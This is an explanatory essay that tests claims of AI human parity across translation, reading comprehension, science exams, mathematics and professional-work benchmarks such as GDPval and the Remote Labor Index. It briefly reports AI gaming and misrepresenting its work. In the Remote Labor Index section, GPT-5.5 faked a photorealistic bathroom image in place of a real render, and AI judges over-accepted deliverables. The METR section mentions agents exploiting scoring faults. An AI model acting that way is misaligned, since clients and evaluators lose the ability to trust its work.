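In March 2018 Microsoft announced parity in translating news from Chinese into English. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English version and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and translations the company had commissioned from professionals averaged 68.5. Hassan and colleagues cautioned that the result might not extend to other languages or subjects, and that parity did not mean the translations were free of errors.

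Their definition makes parity easier to reach in a small study. For example, they also tested English versions that people had made by correcting the output of Google Translate. In one round of ratings, these did not differ significantly from Microsoft's best systems, but when the researchers pooled three rounds, the systems were significantly better. The main comparison was less affected by this problem, because each translation had more than 1,800 ratings and the averages were only half a point apart.

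The more serious problems were with the raters and the texts. Two groups made this case later in 2018: Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), and Antonio Toral and colleagues in a separate paper. Members of both groups then combined and extended the work in Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*. They used the same Microsoft translations and varied the conditions:

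- Raters. Two professional translators ranked the human version significantly above the machine's. Three language-technology researchers, all native speakers of Chinese, also put it first, but by a smaller margin that was not significant.
- Context. Professional translators who judged single sentences for accuracy preferred the machine 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4%, which is not a significant difference. When they read whole articles, they preferred the human translation by 52% to 37%. In one article the machine called the same event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Someone who sees only the second sentence may not notice.
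- Source text. Half of the Chinese sentences were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, and here the sentences first written in Chinese had a vocabulary about 13% more varied. Raters significantly preferred the human translation of the original Chinese sentences. For the others they had no significant preference, and the machine was slightly ahead.

These experiments were small, with four or five raters in each. Stronger evidence came from the annual contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In 2018, an English–Czech system scored higher than the human translation in that contest. The organisers then adopted two of the critics' proposals, using only original source texts and showing raters the surrounding document. In 2019, the same system did significantly worse than the human translation.

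The result also depends on the human translation used for comparison. Läubli and colleagues ordered a second one from another agency, which edited it heavily for fluency and dropped some of the content. When raters compared whole articles for accuracy, they did not significantly prefer this version to the machine's. One researcher then checked translations of 150 sentences without knowing who had produced them, and found at least one error in 118 of the machine's, 103 of the second agency's and 81 of the original professionals'. The 2018 system was worse than good professional work but close to some paid translation.

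Machines have improved a great deal since then. WMT groups the top translations into a winning cluster, in which none is significantly worse than the others. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that human translations were in that cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs. In 2025 they were in it for 6 of 15, so in the other nine at least one system was significantly better than the human translator. The 2025 contest met the main objections to Microsoft's study, since professional annotators judged the translations, the sources were whole documents in their original language, and the organisers picked difficult texts where they had enough to choose from.

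Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at WMT contests in which annotators marked and classified every error. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. The exception in the earlier years was Chinese–English, the pair in Microsoft's announcement, where the human translation ranked 12th of 16 in 2023. But that translation was poor, with at least one error in 87% of its segments. WMT's human translations come from whichever translators the organisers commissioned, so a low rank does not mean that machines now match the best literary or legal translators.

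People can still find sentences that machines mistranslate. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", which three leading systems translated into Czech with a feminine word for the nurses. The best of 29 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed about 40% of a selected set of text examples, while the human translations passed nearly all. This gap results from how the researchers chose the examples, since they accepted one only if most of the models they tried failed on it and the contributor's own translation passed. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how people and machines compare on ordinary text.

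In a smaller experiment on the same examples, 22 bilingual annotators rated translations without being told what made the sentences difficult. They gave the human versions 81 out of 100 and Gemini's 77. After reading what to check for, they raised the human score to 91 and lowered Gemini's to 68. Even on sentences chosen because machines fail on them, fluent readers missed many of the failures until they knew what to look for. The crowd workers of 2018 may have missed errors for the same reason, and some of today's favourable ratings may also be too generous.

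By 2025, then, Microsoft's claim had come true for a number of language pairs, if the comparison is with translations commissioned for a contest.

### Answering questions about a text

SQuAD, which Stanford researchers released in 2016, tests reading with questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The test-taker marks the shortest stretch of text that answers each question. The researchers calculated the human score by checking one crowd worker's answers against those of the others. In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft matched the expected answers word for word on 82.4% and 82.7% of questions, compared with 82.3% for people. News headlines reported that AI had beaten people at reading.

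Much of the human "error" here comes from people who understood the paragraph but marked slightly different words, such as "1066" and "in 1066". A system trained on tens of thousands of answers from crowd workers can also learn which words they usually include. Declerck and colleagues report that by 2023 the best systems were 8.3 points ahead of people on this version of the test. On the second version, where some questions have no answer and the human score comes from a majority vote, the lead was 4.1 points.

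Systems from Microsoft and Google passed the average human score on SuperGLUE's ten tasks around the start of 2021, and by 2023 people ranked eighth on its leaderboard. The best systems outscored people on six tasks. One of the largest gaps was on a reading task called MultiRC, where people scored 81.8 and the best system 89.6. Test-takers judge each possible answer to a question separately. In one case the answer key marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as wrong, so a careful reader who accepts both loses marks, as with the error about shower gel.

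Declerck and colleagues gave 25 participants at a conference in Copenhagen six questions from another task, in which people decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On three of the questions, most participants disagreed with the answer key. For instance, 17 of the 24 who answered thought that "fall" means different things in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but the meaning is the same according to the key. Six questions are too few to show how common such disagreements are.

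GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, provides broader evidence. Declerck and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman compared people with systems on just the questions where all five annotators agreed. This improved people's scores relative to the systems' by more than 3 points on average. On some tasks the systems did worse on these clear questions than on the full test, which suggests they had learned quirks of the data.

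The high scores also came from specialised systems trained on examples of each task. ChatGPT, tested in 2023 without such training, got 58% on a task that asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. Guessing would give 50%, while people scored 100% and the best specialised system scored 99.4%. The specialised systems' scores were therefore a poor guide to what a general-purpose model could do at the time.

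Declerck and colleagues conclude that the claims of superhuman performance had no adequate basis. They add that nobody had shown the opposite either, because the machines might still have beaten people on a fair test. The evidence from clear questions makes such a win less likely for the early systems. Today's models are far more capable, but that doesn't make the old measurements any better. Leading developers have since largely stopped reporting SQuAD and SuperGLUE scores.

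### Small leads over uncertain human scores

In three of the four cases, researchers had at least two human scores for the same test, and those scores differed by more than the lead the system's developers announced.

| Test | System's first announced lead | Difference between two human scores |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.2 points | 6.9 points (two annotators) |
| Switchboard | 0.1 points | 0.8 points (Microsoft's transcribers and IBM's best) |
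| CallHome | 0.3 points | 4.5 points (the same) |
| Chinese–English news | 0.5 points | 6.4 points (two human translations) |

With leads this small, the outcome depended on which people were chosen for the comparison. The ImageNet researchers could have announced a machine victory in 2014 if they had relied on their second annotator, and Microsoft could not have claimed parity in 2016 if it had hired IBM's transcribers. The second human translation in the last row is the one WMT originally supplied. Microsoft replaced it because it contained errors, and the replacement made the comparison harder for Microsoft's own system.

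The other common weakness was that tests reused familiar material. Systems lost more accuracy than people on new photographs and on calls between friends, and accuracy also dropped in question answering. Declerck and colleagues describe a language model whose accuracy on one set of questions fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. The WMT organisers try to prevent this by collecting recent texts, and for 2025 they used news articles from February of that year. This makes the machines' lead in nine language pairs harder to dismiss than any of the earlier announcements.

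## Has AI reached human level in mathematics and on expert examinations?

Announcements of human parity up to 2021 mostly compared machines with crowd workers and hired professionals on everyday skills such as reading and transcription. Developers have since turned to questions that most people cannot answer, and they now compare machines with people who have doctorates or, in mathematics, with the whole profession.

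### Graduate-level science questions

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to be "Google-proof", meaning a web search would not help an outsider much. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right, although they could use the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the right field got 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they later identified.

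Developers usually report scores on a subset called GPQA Diamond. It contains 198 questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that no more than one in three non-experts got right, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*. These validators can't serve as a human baseline for Diamond, because selecting only questions they had answered correctly puts their score close to 100%.

The usually cited expert score of about 70% comes from a separate test, which OpenAI ran for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The company recruited experts with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions and compared their results with those of its new model, o1. The announcement doesn't specify how many experts took part, how long they had or whether they could look things up.

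These gaps mattered in September 2024 because o1's lead over the experts was small. OpenAI reported 77.3% with one attempt per question. Vals AI measured 73.2% for the same model, about six questions above the experts' average. o1 also did much better in physics (93%) than in chemistry (65%). OpenAI cautioned that o1 was not "more capable than a PhD in all respects".

The lead is now much larger:

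| Test-taker | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with web access | All 448 | 34% |
| Experts in the relevant field | All 448 | 65% |
| OpenAI's recruited experts | Diamond | about 70% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | Diamond | 39% |
| o1, September 2024 | Diamond | 77% |
| GPT-5.2, late 2025 | Diamond | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | Diamond | 96% |

OpenAI reported the GPT-5.2 score itself, and the last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra gets about seven questions wrong, while the average recruited expert would get about 59 wrong. OpenAI's sample would have to be very unrepresentative to explain a difference that large. Contamination may explain some of the lead, since the questions have been public for three years, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it. The best models therefore do better than the average specialist working in their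 own field on short science questions with a known answer. They also do this in three fields at once, and the 34% score suggests few people could.

The scores don't show that models beat the best specialists, because experts had answered every Diamond question correctly before it entered the set. The test also can't show much further progress. The ten best models on Vals AI's list are within four or five questions of each other, and the company no longer runs the test on new models.

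### An exam without a human baseline

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, on topics as varied as Biblical Hebrew syllables and hummingbird tendons. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 contributors and described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The two organizations offered $500,000 in prizes and tested each submission on several leading models. Only questions the models got wrong went on to human reviewers. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this first test.

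Scores were very low at first. GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1 got 8.0%, partly because the exam's builders had removed questions that such models could answer. GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and was not used in the filtering, got 25.3%. That November, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools.

The exam's builders say the low scores show "a marked gap" between models and human experts. There is a gap in the sense that somebody knows the answer to each question. But the builders gave the exam only to models, and a human score would depend on who took it. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions and chemistry 7%. A chemist who answered every chemistry question and nothing else would score 7%, well below GPT-5. A panel with a specialist for every subject might score far above any model. Both would be reasonable comparison groups, but nobody has tested either.

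Without a human baseline, the exam can still rank models, track their progress and test whether their stated confidence matches their accuracy, but it can't show whether AI is above or below human level. When the exam's builders asked each model how confident it was in each answer, most gave wrong answers with high confidence.

Even a high score would be hard to interpret. The test's builders recruited students from leading American universities to work through samples of the questions, and they estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers. If all of those answers were wrong, a perfect test-taker would score about 85%. The builders also say that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but not an ability to do independent research.

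### From school contests to research mathematics

In mathematics, AI was first compared with high-school students. OpenAI said in 2024 that o1 placed among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the country's strongest high-school mathematicians. That ranking depended on a score of 13.9, which o1 reached by producing 1,000 answers to each question and using a scoring program to choose among them. With one attempt, which is all that students get, it averaged 11.1.

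The International Mathematical Olympiad offered a much fairer comparison. Each country sends up to six school students, who have two sessions of four and a half hours to write full proofs for six problems. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI worked within the same time limits, and each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. Roughly a tenth of the 630 contestants won gold. Five students got full marks, so the systems matched gold medallists but not the very best contestants.

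Official judges marked Google DeepMind's proofs by the criteria they used for the students, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its own. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) praises this use of official judges because the AI test could rely on a marking process refined over decades. The test also came with hundreds of motivated human test-takers, which few benchmarks have.

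AI systems were next compared with specialists, using FrontierMath, a set of problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from professional mathematicians. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer program can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026. By the middle of the year, GPT-5.5 had reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 88%, both at maximum reasoning effort, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI system had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

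Epoch AI corrected errors in the problems during that time, so the first and last scores aren't from identical tests. But the corrections cannot explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%. In late 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of FrontierMath problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate.

Fable 5 scored 87% on the three easier tiers, almost the same as on Tier 4, so the problems that mathematicians had considered hardest were evidently no harder for it than the rest.

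Tier 4 has no measured human baseline either. The closest is from a 2025 Epoch AI contest with 23 problems, mostly from the easier tiers. Eight teams of specialists and strong students had four and a half hours and could use the internet. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model even then, solved 22%. People given weeks would have done much better, so this is a baseline for quick work. Still, Tier 4 covers so many branches of mathematics that probably no single person could get near 97.6% in any reasonable time.

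### Problems that nobody had solved

All these tests use problems with known answers. In 2026, AI systems also solved several famous problems that nobody had solved before.

**Unit distances (May).** Three dots on a sheet of paper can form three pairs exactly one centimetre apart, if they make a triangle with equal sides, and four dots can form five. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how fast the largest possible number of such pairs grows as the number of dots increases. He conjectured that no arrangement gives substantially more such pairs than a carefully scaled square grid. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements that do. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

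**The Jacobian conjecture (July).** Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to this conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is about formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A calculation from calculus, the Jacobian determinant, shows whether such a formula can be reversed for small changes around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another formula of the same kind reverses the original completely. This is true with one variable, because a curve with the same slope everywhere is a straight line. The counterexample has three variables, so the conjecture is false for three or more. The two-variable case remains open.

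Checking the counterexample takes only routine algebra to compute the determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the check is extremely quick, and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the example.

The question came from a person, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the result on social media and thanked "his close friend Akhil for asking about it", in the words of The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. He also thanked Fable, as a friend, for working during the World Cup final.

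**The Riemann hypothesis (November).** Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a simple formula estimates how many there are up to any limit. Up to a trillion, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate is off by only about 38,000. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros that matter of a particular function, the points where it equals zero, lie on one line. If they do, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit.

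Claude's first reported attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis failed, but Anthropic said in August 2026 that the research version used had improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2%. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

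On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It would fill more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), so nobody could have checked it by reading. Alpöge and Claude had written it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones. People still have to confirm that the final line states the Riemann hypothesis and that the files contain no hidden assumptions. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

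The proof also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis, which concerns the primes in sequences such as 3, 13, 23, 33. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed both results, as he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They also confirmed a much shorter version of the proof, 76,000 lines long, that appeared on 25 November.

Alpöge contributed more to this proof than to the Jacobian counterexample. By his account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because an expert and an AI system produced the proof together, it doesn't show that Claude would have found the approach alone, or that someone without Alpöge's training could have guided it.

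### Why open problems need no baseline

The human score on an open mathematics problem is already known to be zero, because everyone who has tried the problem has failed. Researchers therefore don't have to recruit specialists, set a time limit or choose between the average human score and the best. An AI system that solves the problem has done what no mathematician had. Contamination is also less of a concern, because the training data could not have contained the solution.

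How impressive it is for an AI to solve an open problem depends on how hard people had tried to solve it. If three people once spent an afternoon on a problem, solving it may only show that the system was the first to give it serious attention. By contrast, mathematicians have tried to settle the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and there is a million-dollar prize on offer. As a successor to the saturated tests, Epoch AI now collects open problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and whose solutions a program can check.

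A solved problem shows only that the system succeeded once. If a company tried 1,000 open problems and its model solved 1% of them, it could announce ten breakthroughs without mentioning the 990 failures. The success rate on such problems is therefore unknown. However, the successes are too varied to be flukes in one favourable area. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists results by GPT-6 Astra in six fields, including coding theory, group theory and combinatorics.

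Cost is also hard to judge from a proof. In July an OpenAI user told GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available model, to spend at least eight hours on the cycle double cover conjecture, a fifty-year-old problem about networks. It returned a proof after one hour, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. An hour of one model's time is cheap compared with a mathematician's salary, but it is little guide to the cost of a 250,000-page proof.

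Choosing a problem is a separate skill from solving it, and people chose most of these problems. Mathew suggested the Jacobian conjecture, and an Anthropic employee challenged Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. The August result is a partial exception, since Claude made progress on something it had not set out to improve. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Axios that this work showed AI was "capable of doing interesting mathematical research", and not only of solving problems people give it. Mathematicians also build theories and decide which questions deserve years of work, and none of the results above tests those skills.

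Some mathematicians object that an answer alone is worth less than it seems. They give good reasons to want explanations as well as proofs, but these don't weaken the evidence about AI's ability. Mathew told Fortune (2026) that the Jacobian counterexample was correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about it. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University says in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* that people want to learn something from the answer. Akshay Venkatesh, a winner of the Fields Medal, worries in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians will lose direct experience of understanding. But if a person had found the Jacobian counterexample without being able to explain where it came from, mathematicians would still have credited them with settling the question.

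### Hinton's forecast six months later

In late May 2026, Hinton predicted that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton had just heard that AI had settled one of Erdős's problems using a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply. This was almost certainly the unit distance result.

Hinton reasoned that mathematics is a closed system in which AI can propose its own conjectures, test them and learn from its failures. He compared this to AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, which began by imitating expert players and became far stronger once it learned from its own games. A system can practise without limit if it has a reliable way to check whether it has succeeded.

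For the same reason, the results may not extend to other fields. A computer can check a proof, but it can't settle whether a historian's interpretation is sound or a company's strategy is wise. Progress in mathematics may still help AI with such work, since both need long chains of reasoning, but AI's performance on that work has to be measured separately. Epoch AI suggests submitting AI work to places where people already judge each other's, such as law reviews and writing competitions.

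Hinton's ten-year forecast for mathematics now looks too long if he meant solving problems that someone else has stated. Less than six months after he spoke, Claude and Alpöge proved the field's most famous conjecture. In September, between the Jacobian and Riemann results, OpenAI used a model to show that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, which solved another of the million-dollar problems. A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* likened that result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. The comparison slightly overstates the machines' achievement, because Kasparov was trying to beat Deep Blue, while Alpöge was helping Claude. If Hinton meant everything the best mathematicians do, including deciding what to work on, his forecast is still open.

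## Can AI do professional work as well as people?

Researchers have no answer key for a sales forecast, a floor plan or a nursing note, so they have had to find other ways to compare AI with professionals. OpenAI asked practitioners to choose between AI work and another practitioner's without telling them which was which. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gave AI agents (models that carry out many steps using software tools) freelance projects that people had already completed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a task and then counts how often a model completes it.

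### GDPval: practitioners compare finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), named after gross domestic product, covers 44 occupations whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. They are the ones with the largest total wages in each sector, among those where at least 60% of tasks are digital.

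Professionals in these occupations, who had at least four years of experience and 14 on average, then turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet, slide deck or video that the professional produced in response. OpenAI had practitioners grade 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. Half of these take a professional five hours or more, and the longest takes 100 hours.

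The graders worked in the same occupation as the task's author. They read the request and the files, then looked at two or more unlabelled deliverables and ranked them. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

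The best model in autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The win rate of OpenAI's own models rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o (2024) to 39.0% for GPT-5 (August 2025). OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 83.0% in March 2026.

Because ties count in the model's favor, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, for example, it would score 55%. Claude Opus 4.1 was still somewhat behind, since graders preferred the professional outright in 52.4% of cases. GPT-5.4 was clearly ahead, winning or tying 83.0% of comparisons. The professionals were better than average, because OpenAI required strong résumés and a record of promotion or recognition. The best models had therefore passed experienced practitioners on self-contained tasks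 of this kind by early 2026.

More recent results are harder to compare with human performance. Developers have begun to report scores on GDPval-AA v2, a test derived from GDPval. According to the software company Vellum, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1,853 points in September 2026 and Claude Opus 5 scored 1,824. These scores rank models against one another and don't show how often a model beats a professional.

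Two practitioners who graded the same pair of work samples agreed on which was better 71% of the time. When OpenAI showed other experts the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's version in 23% of their ratings. They rated it acceptable but weaker than the professional's in about half, and bad or worse in roughly 29%, including about 3% where they rated it catastrophic. The catastrophic category covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. GPT-5 lost about 61% of the time, so if those ratings are typical, it made a catastrophic mistake on nearly one task in fifty. A win rate doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, although an employer might care about that more than anything else.

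Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model would save. GPT-5 finished its work about 90 times as fast as a person, but somebody has to review the result and redo it if it isn't good enough. The expected time is the model's time, plus the review, plus the person's own working time multiplied by the chance that the model falls short:

- The model takes about 4 minutes.
- The review takes 109 minutes on average.
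- The professional needs 404 minutes to do the task alone, and has to do so 61% of the time, which adds about 246 minutes.

The total is about 360 minutes, so a professional who tries GPT-5 first works only 1.12 times as fast. Trying GPT-4o first would have made the professional slower. If a model's work were good enough 83% of the time and the review took as long as before, the total would drop to about 180 minutes. These estimates slightly understate how much the models help, because they assume that the professional starts again whenever the model's version is worse than a professional's, even if it is usable.

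### The Remote Labor Index: work that a client would accept

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought samples of past work from 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. After removing unsuitable samples and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each project includes a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. Half of the projects took the professional at least 11.5 hours. The median price was $200, and the most expensive project cost more than $10,000.

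Three people compare each AI deliverable with the professional's. They decide whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority says yes.

Manus, the best agent in October 2025, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Those six were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Evaluators judged 46% of AI deliverables to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete, and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, logo and advertisement images, report writing and interactive charts.

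Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it seems, because two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time. Almost all the deliverables failed, so the evaluators rarely faced a close decision. The researchers expected agreement to fall as the AI agents improved.

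Agents have improved a great deal since then:

| Date of result | Best system so far | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An early version covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to Ifeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, well above Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%.

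Better models account for only part of the rise up to July, because the test setup had changed too. Agents now had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a graphics processor if they needed one. A second agent criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, not far below the freelancers' median price of $200.

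The November figure appears in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 ran at its "high" effort setting, which is not its highest. Such results depend heavily on who judges them. When the Center for AI Safety used an AI model as the judge, the model accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a photorealistic picture of a bathroom, and a judge could notice this only by opening the 3D model. The index therefore still relies on human evaluators.

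A client who gave Fable 5.2 all 240 projects would have to reject more than half of the results. Its score of 41.3% does not mean that it is 41.3% as good as a freelancer, though. A second group of professionals would not score 100% on the same projects either, because some of them would do worse than the person whose work a client had already paid for. Nobody has tested such a group, so it is unclear what score would count as human level.

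### Why the two tests disagreed in autumn 2025

In results released within a few weeks of each other, the best AI came close to experienced professionals on GDPval but scored near zero on the Remote Labor Index. Part of the difference is that the tests covered different models, but GPT-5 was tested on both and had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

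The types of file probably mattered most. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or slides, which a model can largely produce by writing text and code. The freelance projects included far more 3D models, animations, floor plans and games. An agent has to look at these, listen to them or play them to judge their quality, which agents did badly in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents that could not check their own work.

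GDPval's requests also gave more context than the freelance briefs. They usually explained where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what format to use, and graders rated 89% of them as well specified. When OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing. The freelance briefs contained enough information to finish the project, but they were written for a professional who knew the trade.

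Task length can't explain much of the difference between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects were longer, with a median of 11.5 hours against five for GDPval's tasks, and win rates on GDPval were highest for tasks under two hours and fell steadily after that. But on the Remote Labor Index, newer models succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones, and possibly slightly more often. The models of July 2026 could produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly.

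The two benchmarks also used different standards for judging work. Graders on GDPval chose the better deliverable, so a model could lose with usable work. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index asked whether a client would accept the work, which is an easier standard to meet with work that is sound but a bit dull. Under that standard, GPT-5 might have passed about 80% of GDPval tasks, since experts considered most of its losses at least acceptable, and the gap between the two results would have been even wider. Agents on the Remote Labor Index were at a disadvantage, however, because a whole project fails if one essential part is missing, no matter how good the rest is.

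The evaluators also knew which deliverable was the AI's, which may have biased them against it. They spent only 11 minutes on each one, compared with more than an hour in GDPval, so they may have missed subtle strengths. But neither bias nor short reviews would explain the corrupted files.

The GDPval and Remote Labor Index tests both leave out work that involves talking to other people. GDPval also excludes tasks that need proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes anything that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring and project management.

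### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures how difficult a task a model can manage, which win rates and automation rates do not show. It judges difficulty by how long a skilled person needs for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds in half its attempts, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This growth is almost certainly the exponential trend that Bengio cited in London when he forecast AI at the level of an employee in about five years.

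METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent and work as fast as they can. METR paid them extra for speed or success, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the paper.
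2. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is four hours, the square root of 2 × 8.
3. An AI agent tries each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and people check for cheating, such as exploiting a fault in the scoring.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

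The curve is a logistic curve, which runs smoothly from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly 0% for very long ones. It has this formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × (ln h − ln t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h is the 50% horizon. The slope k determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. When t equals h, the right side is zero and the odds are even, so researchers can read h off the curve at that point. The formula uses the logarithm of task length so that going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten hours to twenty.

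### From 50% to 80%

METR's best recent result is a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The 80% horizon of the same model depends on the slope. This example assumes a slope of 1, which is illustrative and not a measured value. The formula then becomes very simple, because the odds of success are the horizon divided by the length of the task:

| Task length for a skilled person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
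|---|---|---|
| 108 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 54 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 27 hours | even | 50% |
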